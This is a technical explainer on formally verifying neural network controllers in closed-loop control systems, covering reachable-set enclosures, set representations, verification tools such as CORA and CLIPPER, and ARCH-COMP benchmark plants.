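# Verifying neural network controllers in closed-loop control systems: the plant models and controller types that current tools support

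## What is a neural network control system, and what does it mean to verify one?

A neural network control system consists of a physical process and a trained neural network that controls it. The two form a feedback loop in which the network receives the current state of the process, returns a command that changes the process, and then receives the new state. Researchers have trained such networks, for example, to keep a car at a safe distance from the one ahead and to issue turn advisories that stop unmanned aircraft from colliding. Verifying such a system means proving that every run from a given set of starting states meets a stated requirement.

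### The loop

Control engineers call the physical process being controlled the *plant*. The plant's *state* x is the list of numbers that determines how it will move next, typically positions and velocities. The *controller* sets the plant's *input* u, such as a torque or an acceleration. An ordinary differential equation, dx/dt = f(x, u), gives the rate at which the state changes as a function f of the present state and input. In a neural network control system, the controller is a neural network N.

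Digital controllers act at intervals. The usual model, which Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022) set out formally in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, is therefore *sample-and-hold*: the controller reads the state at times t_0, t_1, t_2 and so on, and each command stays constant until the next reading. The time between two readings is the *control period*. Written out, the loop is

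dx/dt = f(x(t), u(t)), with u(t) = N(x(t_k)) for t_k ≤ t < t_(k+1).

Between readings the plant keeps moving under a command that the network computed from a state the plant has already left.

A small example comes from ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition of tools for verifying continuous and hybrid systems. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe 12 benchmarks with neural network controllers, and one of them is a single inverted pendulum. A ball of mass 0.5 sits at the end of a massless beam of length 0.5, and a torque T acts on the beam. The state has two components, the angle x₁ between the beam and the upward vertical and the angular velocity x₂. With gravity set to 1 and no friction, the equations reduce to

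dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = 2 sin x₁ + 8T.

The term 2 sin x₁ represents gravity pulling the beam further from upright. The network sets T every 0.05 s. The angle starts between 1.0 and 1.175 radians (about 57 to 67 degrees) and the angular velocity between 0 and 0.2, so the initial set is the rectangle [1.0, 1.175] × [0, 0.2]. The angle must then lie in [0, 1] at every moment from 0.5 s to 1 s. Nearly every starting state is outside that band, so the controller has ten control periods to raise the beam by up to ten degrees. For the next ten periods, it must keep the beam from dropping back or passing upright.

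### Specifications

The *specification* is the property to prove. A safety specification requires that the plant never enter an unsafe set. In the competition's cruise control benchmark, the lead car brakes suddenly, and for the next 5 s the gap must stay at or above 10 plus 1.4 times the following car's speed. A reach specification requires the plant to enter a goal set by a deadline. The competition's unicycle, a simple model of a car, starts a little over 10 units from the origin and must reach a small box around it within 10 s, at the right heading and nearly at rest. Reach-avoid specifications combine the two. For example, a robot must avoid a square obstacle for 6 s and be in a goal square at the end.

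The pendulum does not fit neatly into this scheme. The competition's tables label it "reach" because the beam starts mostly outside the band and has to enter it, but the formula is a condition that must hold throughout a time window. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes signal temporal logic, a specification language that can express such conditions by attaching time intervals to operators such as "always" and "eventually". In this language, the pendulum's requirement is "always, between 0.5 and 1, the angle is at least 0 and at most 1".

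### Checking the network and checking the loop

All these specifications concern the states of the plant, whereas much of the research on verifying neural networks concerns only the outputs of the network. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) states both problems. *Open-loop* verification takes a set of inputs to the network and proves that every resulting output has some property. *Closed-loop* verification takes a set of initial states of the plant and proves that every state the plant later reaches has some property. The two problems have separate competitions, VNN-COMP for networks alone and the ARCH-COMP category for closed loops.

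For the pendulum, an open-loop question might be whether the network outputs a negative torque, which pushes the beam towards upright, for every state in the initial set. Proving this would not show that the torque is strong enough to stop the beam falling. At an angle of 1.175, gravity accelerates the beam away from upright at about 1.85 radians per second squared. A torque of −0.2 has the right sign but contributes only −1.6, so the beam keeps falling. Whether a command is good enough depends on f, which an open-loop check leaves out. The proof would also cover only the first command. By the time of the second command, the first has moved the beam, so the network's input depends on its own earlier output. The same is true of the remaining eighteen commands in the one-second run.

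Aircraft collision avoidance shows how much the difference between open-loop and closed-loop verification can matter. ACAS Xu issues turn advisories to unmanned aircraft, and 45 small networks were an early proposal for replacing its very large lookup table. These networks became a standard test for open-loop verification, which checks properties such as whether the network commands a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analysed the closed loop instead, under generous assumptions (perfect sensors, instant compliance with each advisory, and an intruder that flies straight). The search usually took less than a minute to find starting states from which the original networks steer the aircraft into a near mid-air collision. In one case, the networks turned the aircraft back when it was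 already moving clear of the intruder's path.

### Reachable sets, enclosures and verdicts

The *reachable set* at time t, written R(t), contains every state the system can reach at that time from any state in the initial set. If disturbances such as wind act on the plant, R(t) includes the states reachable under every disturbance within stated bounds. If we knew R(t) for all t, we could verify the system by comparing R(t) with the set of states the specification allows. The pendulum meets its specification exactly when every angle in R(t) lies between 0 and 1 for all t from 0.5 to 1.

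Kochdumper and colleagues note that nobody can compute R(t) exactly for general nonlinear plants, so tools compute an *enclosure*, a set E(t) that is certain to contain R(t) and is usually larger. How tightly E(t) fits R(t) depends largely on the kind of set the tool uses. If E(t) lies inside the permitted region, then R(t) does too, which completes the proof.

An enclosure that touches the unsafe set does not prove that the system is safe or that it is unsafe. Suppose the pendulum's true angles at 0.5 s range from 0.80 to 0.97, and a tool returns an enclosure from 0.75 to 1.03. The enclosure crosses the limit of 1, although no real run does. The enclosure alone cannot distinguish this case from one in which the pendulum really reaches 1.02. To prove that the system reaches a goal set, the enclosure must lie wholly inside that set, because an overlapping enclosure may include true states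 outside it.

The competition's tables therefore use three verdicts. *Verified* means the tool proved the property for all starting states, *falsified* means it found a counterexample, and *unknown* means it did neither. An unknown result is often due to the tool's limits rather than a fault in the controller. On the competition's quadrotor benchmark, the tool JuliaReach returned unknown although its simulations suggested that the controller was correct, while two other tools, CORA and CROWN-Reach, verified the same instance.

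Much of the excess comes from the loop. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021) point out in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* that converting between the sets that suit the plant and those that suit the network loses information in every control period, and the accumulated error can soon make the enclosure useless. One remedy is *splitting*, which means dividing the initial set into pieces and analysing each one separately. JuliaReach verifies the pendulum after splitting its initial rectangle into 12 boxes.

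CORA and CROWN-Reach also verify the pendulum, but a fourth tool, immrax, reports it as falsified. That tool models a network that reacts continuously, with no hold, and under that model a run from the upper corner of the initial set is outside the band at 0.5 s. Both results can be correct because immrax analyzes a different loop from the other tools.

### What simulation can and cannot settle

A specification must hold for every starting state, so a single run that violates it is enough to refute it. Simulation cannot prove it, because the initial set contains infinitely many states and each run follows only one. Bak and Tran showed that even millions of simulations can miss collisions, using collision avoidance networks they already knew to be unsafe. They ran one hundred batches of 1.5 million random encounters for each of two situations. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch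 produced an average of about 17 collisions. With the aircraft closing vertically as well, the average was 0.07, or about seven collisions in 150 million runs, so more than nine in ten batches contained none. In this second situation, random sampling found collisions only with a slow aircraft, at 343 feet per second or less, whereas Bak and Tran's own method found one at 964.

A simulated run that appears to refute a property is a numerical approximation, so the violation could in principle be an artefact of rounding or step size. According to Sasaki and colleagues, CORA's developers therefore repeat any violating run with reachability analysis, which encloses the numerical error, before they count the benchmark as falsified. JuliaReach uses a similar precaution.

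A verification method is *sound* if every system it verifies meets the specification, and *complete* if it always arrives at a proof or a counterexample. A method that computes one enclosure and then stops is sound if it accounts for rounding errors, but it is incomplete because it may return "unknown".

Bak and Tran prove a soundness theorem and a completeness theorem for their method, which rounds the state to a grid before passing it to the network and searches backwards from collisions. Refining the grid eventually yields either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a collision in the original one. A safety proof does not carry over to the original networks, so it applies to an aircraft only if the rounding step is installed there too. For an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they obtained such a proof in about 32 minutes, after checking 3.7 million cases.

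### Why exact answers are out of reach

*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) shows that no algorithm can settle every case of the reachability problem if the number of control periods has no limit. Earlier work had established this undecidability for sufficiently complicated plants without any controller, and for hybrid automata, which are models with several modes, each with its own differential equations, and rules for jumping between them. Schilling and Zimmermann show that the result holds even when the plant simply takes the network's command as its next state, the network has three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, and there is a single starting state.

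The proof shows that the loop can simulate a two-counter machine, a program whose only memory is its current line number and two counters. Its instructions can add one to a counter, subtract one, jump to another line if a counter is zero, or stop. The three components of the plant's state hold the line number and the two counters. The network has a block of neurons for each line of the program, built from ReLU units, which output max(z, 0) for an input z. Each block uses these units to test whether the current line number p equals its own line number l. For whole numbers p and l, the expression max(p − l + 1, 0) − 2 max(p − l, 0) + max(p − l − 1, 0) equals 1 if p = l and 0 otherwise. The block for the current line updates the three numbers, and the other blocks pass them through unchanged. Each trip round the loop executes one instruction, and the target set is the line with the stop instruction.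 An algorithm that decided reachability would therefore decide whether the program stops, which no algorithm can do for every two-counter machine.

A partial answer is still possible for plants that move in discrete time steps and switch between linear rules. For these, Schilling and Zimmermann give a procedure that checks which states the system can reach in one step, then in two, and so on. It eventually finds a target state if one is reachable, but otherwise runs forever. This is less useful for safety than the reverse would be, because the procedure can detect any unsafe system but can't confirm that a system is safe.

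Limiting the time horizon removes this obstacle for these plants, because the procedure can decide the question for any fixed number of steps. But the computation can still take too long. Verifying even a single pass through a ReLU network, with linear constraints on inputs and outputs, is NP-complete, and every known exact method can take exponential time in the worst case. For networks with sigmoid units, which are smooth, decidability is only partly settled. Ivanov and colleagues prove it for networks with one hidden layer under mild conditions on the weights, but their result for deeper networks holds only if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true. For a general nonlinear plant, the exact reachable set is not computable even over a limited time horizon.

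Tools therefore compute enclosures up to a fixed time. For the pendulum, that time is 1 s, so the proof covers only the first twenty commands.

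## How do tools follow the network and the plant together through time?

To enclose the pendulum's states over the first second, a tool runs the same computation twenty times, once per control period. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019) describe this computation for a general plant and network in *ReachNN*, and Kochdumper and colleagues follow the same steps in CORA. E_k denotes the enclosure of the states at reading k.

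1. The tool passes E_k through the network and obtains a set U_k that contains the command N(x) for every state x in E_k.
2. It solves the plant's equations for the states in E_k and the commands in U_k together, over one control period. This gives a chain of sets that cover the motion between the two readings, and a set E_(k+1) that encloses the states at the next reading.
3. It compares these sets with the specification.
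4. It starts again from E_(k+1).

E_0 is the initial set, so it contains every possible starting state. If E_k contains every state possible at reading k, steps 1 and 2 account for all of them, so E_(k+1) contains every state possible at the next reading. By induction, every enclosure contains all the states possible at its reading, even if the sets are crude.

For step 2, Kochdumper and colleagues append the command to the state as an extra coordinate that stays constant during the control period (du/dt = 0). The plant solver (described in the next section) then handles an ordinary system whose starting set consists of pairs (x, u). In the real loop, each state x has exactly one command, N(x), so any pair with a different command is false. How fast the enclosure grows depends heavily on how many false pairs the starting set contains.

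### An example by hand

A simple example is a plant with one state that moves in discrete steps, x⁺ = x + 0.5u, where x⁺ is the next state. The controller is a network with two ReLU units that sets u = N(x) = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x). If x is positive, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs x. If x is negative, the first outputs −x and the second outputs 0. Either way N(x) = −x, so the closed loop is x⁺ = x − 0.5x = 0.5x. If x starts in [−1, 1], the exact reachable set has half-width 0.5 after one step, 0.25 after two and 0.125 after three.

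If a tool stores only ranges, then for x in [−r, r] it finds that each ReLU output lies in [0, r] and the command lies in [−r, r]. That command range is exact, but the tool doesn't record which command belongs to which state, so it must allow for x = r together with u = r, which gives x⁺ = r + 0.5r = 1.5r. Starting from r = 1, the half-width grows to 1.5, then 2.25, then 3.375. After three steps the enclosure is 27 times too wide, and the loop appears unstable even though the state halves at every step. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) make the general point in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* that, barring pathological examples, no controller applies both of its extreme commands at every state.

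*Linear bounds* keep some of the relation between state and command by enclosing the command between two linear functions of the state. A tool builds these functions from bounds on the individual ReLU units. Let the input z of a unit range over [a, b] with a < 0 < b. The unit's graph is flat from (a, 0) to the origin and then rises to (b, b). The smallest convex region containing the graph is the triangle with those three corners, so this step is called the *triangle relaxation*. The triangle's top edge is the line b(z − a)/(b − a), and its lower edges are the lines 0 and z. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on a widely used network verifier, explains that a tool that wants a single lower line can use λz for any slope λ from 0 to 1. When the input range lies on one side of zero, the unit is linear and needs no relaxation.

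In the example both units have inputs in [−r, r], so the upper line is 0.5z + 0.5r. With λ = 0.5 the lower line is 0.5z, and therefore

0.5x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5r and −0.5x ≤ ReLU(−x) ≤ −0.5x + 0.5r.

The network subtracts ReLU(x) from ReLU(−x). Its upper bound combines the upper line of ReLU(−x) with the lower line of ReLU(x), which gives −x + 0.5r. Its lower bound uses the opposite lines and gives −x − 0.5r. Substituting these bounds into the plant equation puts x⁺ between 0.5x − 0.25r and 0.5x + 0.25r. Since |x| ≤ r, it follows that |x⁺| ≤ 0.75r. The half-width shrinks by a factor of 0.75 per step, to 0.75, 0.5625 and about 0.42. The enclosure now shrinks, like the state of the real loop, but its half-width after three steps is still more than three times the exact value.

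The result depends on the slope λ, since the same calculation with a general λ gives a factor of 1 − 0.5λ. With λ = 0 the enclosure never shrinks, and with λ = 1 it halves at each step, which is the true answer. Different networks and specifications favour different slopes, so α-CROWN treats the slope of every such unit as a free parameter and improves it by gradient steps. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the tool can stop the search at any time.

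For deeper networks, Li and colleagues describe a backward pass. The tool starts from the output and replaces each unit of the last layer with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the unit's coefficient. It then substitutes the formula for that layer's inputs and repeats this layer by layer until only the network's own input remains. The lines depend on the ranges [a, b], so the tool must find them first, usually by running the same procedure on the earlier layers. One pass takes about as much computation as a gradient.

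### Two ways in which an enclosure grows

The ranges grow to 3.375 because of *lost dependency*. The state x enters the calculation twice, once in the plant and once in the network, and the tool lets the two occurrences vary independently. The smaller overestimate that remains in the linear-bound calculation has the same cause. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) exceed their lower lines, 0.5x and −0.5x, by exactly 0.5|x| each, so the two errors cancel when one function is subtracted from the other. A tool that bounds each unit separately misses this cancellation and adds 0.5r of slack in each direction.

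*Wrapping* happens when the true set takes on a shape that the stored kind of set cannot match, so the tool has to enclose it in a larger set. For example, a plant with two states might only rotate the plane by 45 degrees per step, starting from the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. After one step, the true set is a square standing on its corner. A tool that stores boxes has to enclose it in an upright square with a half-width of √2, or about 1.41. The next step rotates this larger square, and the tool has to enclose it again. After eight steps, a full turn, the true set is the original square, but the box has a half-width of 16. All of this growth comes from wrapping, since the example has no network and no function to approximate.

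### What each kind of set can record

A *box* gives a range for each coordinate. It takes only 2n numbers for n coordinates, but it cannot express any relation between the coordinates. In the example above, the true pairs of state and command form a line segment from (−1, 1) to (1, −1), and the smallest box around it is the whole square.

A *zonotope* is the set of all points c + β₁g₁ + … + β_m g_m, where c is a centre, the vectors g_j are its *generators*, and each coefficient β_j ranges over [−1, 1]. The segment of true pairs is a zonotope with centre zero and the single generator (1, −1). The plant maps that generator to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the exact half-width. Any linear map can be applied exactly to the centre and generators, so the rotation causes no growth. But zonotopes are convex and symmetric about their centre, so they have to cover the asymmetric ReLU triangle with a parallelogram.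 With inputs in [−r, r], the sides of the parallelogram are the lines 0.5z and 0.5z + 0.5r, so zonotopes also give a factor of 0.75. Each relaxed unit adds a generator for its error. To keep the number of generators manageable, tools periodically enclose the set in a simpler zonotope, which reintroduces some wrapping.

A *star set* has the form c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m, where the coefficients α_i must satisfy a list of linear inequalities. It can represent any bounded convex polytope, including the triangle with both lower edges. This makes the result in the example exact, because at x = r the edge z raises the lower bound on ReLU(x) to r, so x⁺ cannot exceed 0.5r. Star sets are slower to compute with, since finding the range of a coordinate requires solving a linear program, whereas a zonotope requires only a sum over its generators.

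A convex set that encloses a curve also includes points off the curve. If the pairs of state and command lie on the arc (s, s²) for s from −1 to 1, which has no area, the smallest convex set around them has an area of 4/3 and the smallest box an area of 2. *Taylor models* can follow such a curve. A Taylor model consists of a polynomial p and an interval I such that the quantity of interest lies in p(x₀) + I for every initial state x₀. The state after ten control periods and the command computed from it are then both expressed in terms of the same x₀, which preserves most of the relationship between them. The interval I covers what the polynomial fails to capture. Huang and colleagues report that Taylor models limit the build-up of error far better than pure interval arithmetic. However, I is itself a box, so its contents still suffer from lost dependency and wrapping.

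*Polynomial zonotopes* add products of coefficients to the zonotope formula. Some generators are multiplied by terms such as α₁³α₂, and the same factors α, each in [−1, 1], may appear in the terms of many generators. Each of the other generators has its own coefficient β, as in an ordinary zonotope. For example, the arc (s, s²) is a polynomial zonotope with one shared factor, s. When CORA joins the set of states to the set of commands, it keeps their shared factors, which preserves most of the information about which command goes with which state. It puts the errors in the β part, where Kochdumper and colleagues argue they grow more slowly than in the interval of a Taylor model.

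They also approximate each ReLU by a parabola instead of a line. For inputs in [−r, r], the parabola is (z + r)²/(4r), which lies between 0 and 0.25r above the ReLU. In the example, the squared terms of the two units cancel and leave −x, with an error of at most 0.25r either way. The plant then gives x⁺ = 0.5x, plus or minus at most 0.125r, so the half-width after the first step is 0.625, compared with 0.75 for zonotopes.

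*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows that no polynomial zonotope of any degree reproduces the curve of a sigmoid unit exactly, so some error term is unavoidable. It also shows that Taylor expansions can be loose on wide sets, because they match a function at one point and converge only out to the distance of the function's nearest singularity in the complex plane. For 1/(1 + 25x²) expanded at zero, that distance is 0.2. On the interval [−1, 1], a degree-10 Taylor expansion gives an enclosure about 30 million times wider than the true range, and a higher degree makes it worse. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, which fits the whole interval, gives an enclosure 1.3 times the true width. On some closed loops in the paper, this change alone is enough to prove a property that was "unknown" with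 Taylor expansions. The advantage applies to functions with nearby singularities, such as rational terms and sharp sigmoid switches; on polynomial plants the two kinds of expansion give identical results.

### Splitting

Tools that keep the Taylor expansion can split the sets it has to cover into smaller ones, which helps reduce error from every source described so far.

Splitting the starting range reduces the excess for the tool that stored only ranges. If [−1, 1] is cut into m equal pieces, each has a half-width of 1/m. The centre of each piece halves at every step, as in the real loop, but the half-width still grows by a factor of 1.5. After three steps the pieces together reach 0.125 + 3.25/m, so the excess over the true bound of 0.125 is inversely proportional to m. Eleven pieces give 0.42, the same as the linear bounds achieved without splitting. Keeping the excess below 0.1 requires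 33 pieces for three steps and 577 for ten, because the error from the lost dependency still compounds within every piece.

Linear bounds need far fewer cuts. After one cut at zero, each ReLU unit's input has a constant sign on each half, so both units are linear there and the bounds are exact. The halves [0, 1] and [−1, 0] shrink to [0, 0.5] and [−0.5, 0], which also each lie on one side of zero, so the bounds stay exact at every later step. Li and colleagues say splitting works so well with ReLU networks partly because most units are linear on small enough pieces.

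Partitioning the initial set into a uniform grid scales poorly because, for a fixed number of parts per coordinate, the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of states. Dividing each coordinate into ten parts makes 100 pieces for the pendulum's two states, but a trillion for the twelve states of the competition's quadrotor. Even halving each of the quadrotor's coordinates makes 4,096 pieces. Everett and colleagues therefore recommend partitioning for initial sets that are large but low-dimensional.

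Tools therefore try to cut only where it helps. One rule halves the longest side of a piece. Another multiplies the length of each side by its coefficient in the current linear bound and cuts the side with the largest product, since that coordinate contributes most to the looseness. Li and colleagues usually prefer the second rule, although it is not always better. Everett and colleagues simulate the system from random starting states and keep cutting the piece whose enclosure extends furthest beyond the simulated states. Pieces are independent, so a graphics processor can work on them in parallel, and the verifier that Li and colleagues describe handles tens of thousands at once. Parallel hardware raises the number of pieces a tool can process by a large constant factor, but the number needed still grows exponentially with the number of coordinates that require cutting.

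### Families of tools

The first tools for closed loops combined methods for networks with existing methods for plants, according to the survey by Manganaris and colleagues. Tools still differ mainly in how they join the two. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) distinguishes tools that propagate sets forward through time from tools that give the whole problem to a solver. Some of the tools that propagate sets use one kind of set throughout, while others convert between two kinds.

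CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both network and plant. POLAR uses Taylor models for both and approximates individual neurons by Bernstein polynomials, which need only a function's values on a grid and so also work for activation functions that are not differentiable everywhere. With a single representation, the tool does not have to convert between types of set, and it keeps track of how the command depends on the state as it moves between network and plant. Akinwande and colleagues see a drawback in analyzing the network with methods designed for plants, because these need more computation as the number of states and the size of the network grow.

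JuliaReach follows the plant with Taylor models and the network with zonotopes. Kochdumper and colleagues say the tool's bottleneck is the loss of dependencies when a set in one representation is enclosed in the other. They were promoting a competing method, although one of them, Christian Schilling, is a JuliaReach developer.

CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds for the network with Taylor models for the plant, and splits the initial set when the result is too loose. Sasaki and colleagues report that the combination is symbolic and that a paper on the algorithm is still in preparation. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes how such a combination can work. If the upper and lower bounds on the command have the same slope, they amount to a linear polynomial plus an interval, which is a Taylor model of degree one. The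 bounds −x + 0.5r and −x − 0.5r from the example have this form, with polynomial −x and interval [−0.5r, 0.5r]. A tool that forces the two slopes to agree can feed the network's output straight into the Taylor-model calculation for the plant. Forcing them to agree can loosen the bounds where the best upper and lower slopes differ.

The tool immrax also uses linear bounds for the network. It builds a larger system whose state consists of bounds on the original system's state. The method is quick because simulating one trajectory of the larger system gives an enclosure of all runs of the original.

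OVERTVerify and OvertPoly translate the network and plant into one *mixed-integer linear program*, a set of linear constraints in which some variables may only be 0 or 1. A ReLU unit with input z in [a, b] and output y becomes

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ bδ and y ≤ z − a(1 − δ), with δ equal to 0 or 1.

The constraints force y = z if δ is 1 and y = 0 if δ is 0. This encoding is exact, so for the example a solver that maximises the state over three linked steps returns 0.125. For a nonlinear plant, the tools first enclose each function between piecewise linear surfaces over a grid, and this step introduces any looseness. The solver handles the whole loop at once, so neither lost dependency nor wrapping arises between linked steps. The main obstacle is the number of 0-or-1 variables, since a network with 100 switching units, followed for 50 steps, needs 5,000 of them for the network alone. According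 to Akinwande and colleagues, who built OvertPoly, the approach does not scale to large networks, and it excludes smooth units such as sigmoids, which linear constraints cannot encode exactly.

### CLIPPER

CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues published in September 2026, keeps the idea of treating the whole loop as one object but replaces the solver with linear bounds and splitting. It works in discrete time. For a time step h, the next state is

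x_(t+1) = x_t + h(F(x_t) + B N(x_t) + ε_t),

where F describes the plant's own motion, the matrix B says how the commands act on the states, and ε_t is a bounded disturbance. CLIPPER writes out all T steps as one *computation graph*, a diagram of elementary operations in which each operation feeds its result to later ones. The graph contains T copies of the network and T copies of the plant, linked through the states x₁ to x_T. Tools for open-loop verification already know how to pass linear bounds through such graphs, as long as every nonlinear operation in them comes with linear bounds of its own.

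ReLU and sigmoid units have such bounds. For the plant, CLIPPER starts from the same grid-based surfaces as OvertPoly and places one plane below them and one above. Each plane can have any slope, because CLIPPER then shifts it until no grid point of the surface is on the wrong side. For x² on [−1, 1] with grid points −1, 0 and 1, the values 1, 0 and 1 define a valid upper surface, and the values 0.75, −0.25 and 0.75 a valid lower one. Lines with slope zero then give −0.25 ≤ x² ≤ 1, a gap of 1.25. If CLIPPER splits the interval at 0, it can use slope 1 on the right half, which gives x − 0.25 ≤ x² ≤ x, a gap of 0.25. Slope −1 gives the same gap on the left half.

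With bounds for every operation in place, the algorithm keeps a list of open subproblems, which at first contains only the full problem.

1. It takes a subproblem from the list and computes linear bounds through the graph.
2. If the bounds prove the specification, it discards the subproblem as solved.
3. Otherwise it looks for a counterexample among the subproblem's starting states and stops if it finds one.
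4. If it finds none, it divides the subproblem in two and adds both halves to the list.

When the list is empty, the specification holds. Every run in a subproblem is also in at least one of its halves, so dividing a subproblem loses no runs.

CLIPPER can split a subproblem by cutting either a neuron's input range or the range of a state coordinate. For a ReLU unit, a cut at zero makes the unit linear in both halves. A state coordinate can be cut at the start or at a later step. For example, the third coordinate at step 15 could be at most 0.2 in one half and at least 0.2 in the other. Such a cut tightens the bounds on every plant function that uses the coordinate and narrows the range of inputs the network can receive at that step. CLIPPER uses the gradient to estimate how strongly each state and neuron influences the bound to be proved, and cuts where the influence is greatest. Plant functions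 can be cut only along grid lines, so the two halves sometimes overlap slightly, which adds redundant computation but leaves the proof valid.

Open-loop verification has no counterpart to cutting later states, and Akinwande and colleagues tested this step separately. They used two competition benchmarks, the unicycle and an attitude controller, with a limit of 96 subproblems. Compared with cutting only the initial set, letting CLIPPER also cut later states made the volume of the final enclosure 1.4 times smaller on the unicycle and 1.7 times smaller on the attitude controller. The runs took 25% and 15% longer, respectively. The gain may differ on other benchmarks or with other subproblem limits.

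CLIPPER first computes a box for each step from the previous step's box. This is fast, but it discards the relations between coordinates and between steps. If CLIPPER cannot verify the specification at some step, it recomputes that step *symbolically*, with bounds written as linear functions of the initial state and the disturbances. For the rotating plant, the boxes would grow to a half-width of 16 after eight steps, whereas the symbolic calculation would recover the original square. On nonlinear plants, it recovers only part of the lost precision, because CLIPPER uses the boxes from the first pass to set the range over which it bounds each nonlinear function, and looser boxes give looser bounds. If CLIPPER splits a state's box at a later step, it recomputes the boxes from each piece onwards, which tightens the bounds.

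Akinwande and colleagues also measured how much tightness is lost by bounding the plant with flat planes. On the unicycle, whose equations contain products such as speed times the cosine of the heading, they compared the planes with a method that breaks each product into elementary operations and bounds these one by one. After 15 steps the planes enclosed a volume 3.3 times larger, but took about 12 s to compute and optimise instead of 88 s. CLIPPER compensates for loose bounds by cutting more often. It still reports every enclosure as a box, and Akinwande and colleagues suspect that wrapping is why CORA's zonotope-based sets fit more tightly on the unicycle, where the set of states turns with the vehicle's heading.

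## Which differential-equation plants do tools accept, and does the treatment of time change the verdict?

In every control period, a tool has to enclose the plant's motion under a fixed command. The difficulty depends on the plant's equations. A plant is *linear* if its rate of change is a weighted sum of its states and commands, and *nonlinear* otherwise. Its state changes either in *continuous time*, according to a differential equation, or in *discrete time*, according to a rule that computes the next state from the current one. *Neural Network Control Systems*, a documentation page for the star-set tool NNV, defines one plant class for each of the four combinations and a fifth for plants that switch between modes.

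| Plant | Equation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, continuous time | dx/dt = Ax + Bu | Spacecraft docking |
| Nonlinear, continuous time | dx/dt = f(x, u) | Unicycle, quadrotor |
| Linear, discrete time | x⁺ = Ax + Bu | Vertical collision avoidance |
| Nonlinear, discrete time | x⁺ = f(x, u) | Unicycle in steps of 0.2 s |

A and B are matrices of weights. The network does not have to read the whole state. In NNV's cruise control example, the plant has six states, but the controller receives only three quantities: the distance between the cars, their relative velocity and the following car's speed.

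### Linear and nonlinear benchmarks

In the competition's docking benchmark, a spacecraft approaches a second, passive one. The state consists of its position (s_x, s_y) relative to the second craft and its velocity (v_x, v_y), with

dv_x/dt = 3n²s_x + 2n v_y + u₁/m and dv_y/dt = −2n v_x + u₂/m.

The mass m is 12 kg, and the orbital constant n is 0.001027 radians per second. The orbital terms add less than 0.001 to either acceleration anywhere in the initial set, so the craft moves almost as if it were floating free.

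No tool has solved the benchmark that uses this very simple plant. For 40 s, the speed must not exceed 0.2 plus 2n times the distance between the two craft. CORA and JuliaReach both returned "unknown" in 2026. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the specification, the only nonlinear one in the suite. Some initial states are also close to the speed limit. At the corner where both positions are 70 and both velocities are 0.28, the speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403. JuliaReach does prove the property when the range of velocities is halved, which lowers the speed at the corresponding corner to 0.198.

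The unicycle's equations are nonlinear because they multiply the speed x₄ by the cosine and sine of the heading x₃:

dx₁/dt = x₄ cos x₃, dx₂/dt = x₄ sin x₃, dx₃/dt = u₂ and dx₄/dt = u₁ + w.

Here x₁ and x₂ give the position, and w is a small unknown disturbance. The quadrotor has twelve states, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate. Its equations contain products of up to four factors, such as sin x₇ · sin x₈ · cos x₉ · x₅. Some terms also divide by the cosine of the pitch angle, so the model is undefined when the craft points straight up.

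Other benchmarks are nearly linear. The only nonlinear term in the cruise control plant is air drag, 0.0001 times the square of the speed. TORA, a cart on a spring with a rotating arm inside, also has only one nonlinear term, 0.1 sin x₃, through which the arm's angle x₃ affects the cart's motion.

The vertical collision avoidance benchmark uses one-second time steps. If h is the intruder's altitude relative to the aircraft, c the aircraft's climb rate and a the pilot's acceleration, then h⁺ = h − c − 0.5a and c⁺ = c + a. The plant is linear, but the benchmark switches between nine networks, so the CORA and JuliaReach teams both wrote custom code for it.

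### Enclosing the motion over one control period

A plant with one state, dx/dt = x + u, is enough to show how most of the solvers work. Its controller is u = −2x, with a control period of 0.5. Without control, the state grows exponentially.

For a linear plant under a constant command, there is an exact formula for the state after a time h:

x(t + h) = e^(Ah) x(t) + (∫₀ʰ e^(As) ds) B u.

The *matrix exponential* e^(Ah) is the sum I + Ah + (Ah)²/2 + (Ah)³/6 + …. In the example, A = B = 1 and h = 0.5, so the formula gives 1.649x + 0.649u as the state at the next reading. From x = 1, the controller sets u = −2, and the next state is 0.351. The formula is a linear map of the state and command, so its effect on zonotopes and star sets can be computed exactly.

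A safety proof must also cover the times between readings. A common method joins the set at the start of the step to the set at its end, then pads the result to allow for the path's curvature. Over a step of length h, a path deviates from the straight line between its endpoints by at most h²/8 times its largest second derivative. In the example, that is 0.03125 × 1.649, or about 0.052. Halving the step divides the padding by four, which is why NNV lets the user choose the number of solver steps per control period.

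With a discrete-time linear plant and a ReLU network, the whole loop is piecewise linear, so exact analysis is possible. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes such an analysis using star sets. Computation time rises quickly because ReLU units keep splitting the sets, and the pieces accumulate from one control period to the next. NNV's faster method therefore encloses all the pieces in a single box at each step.

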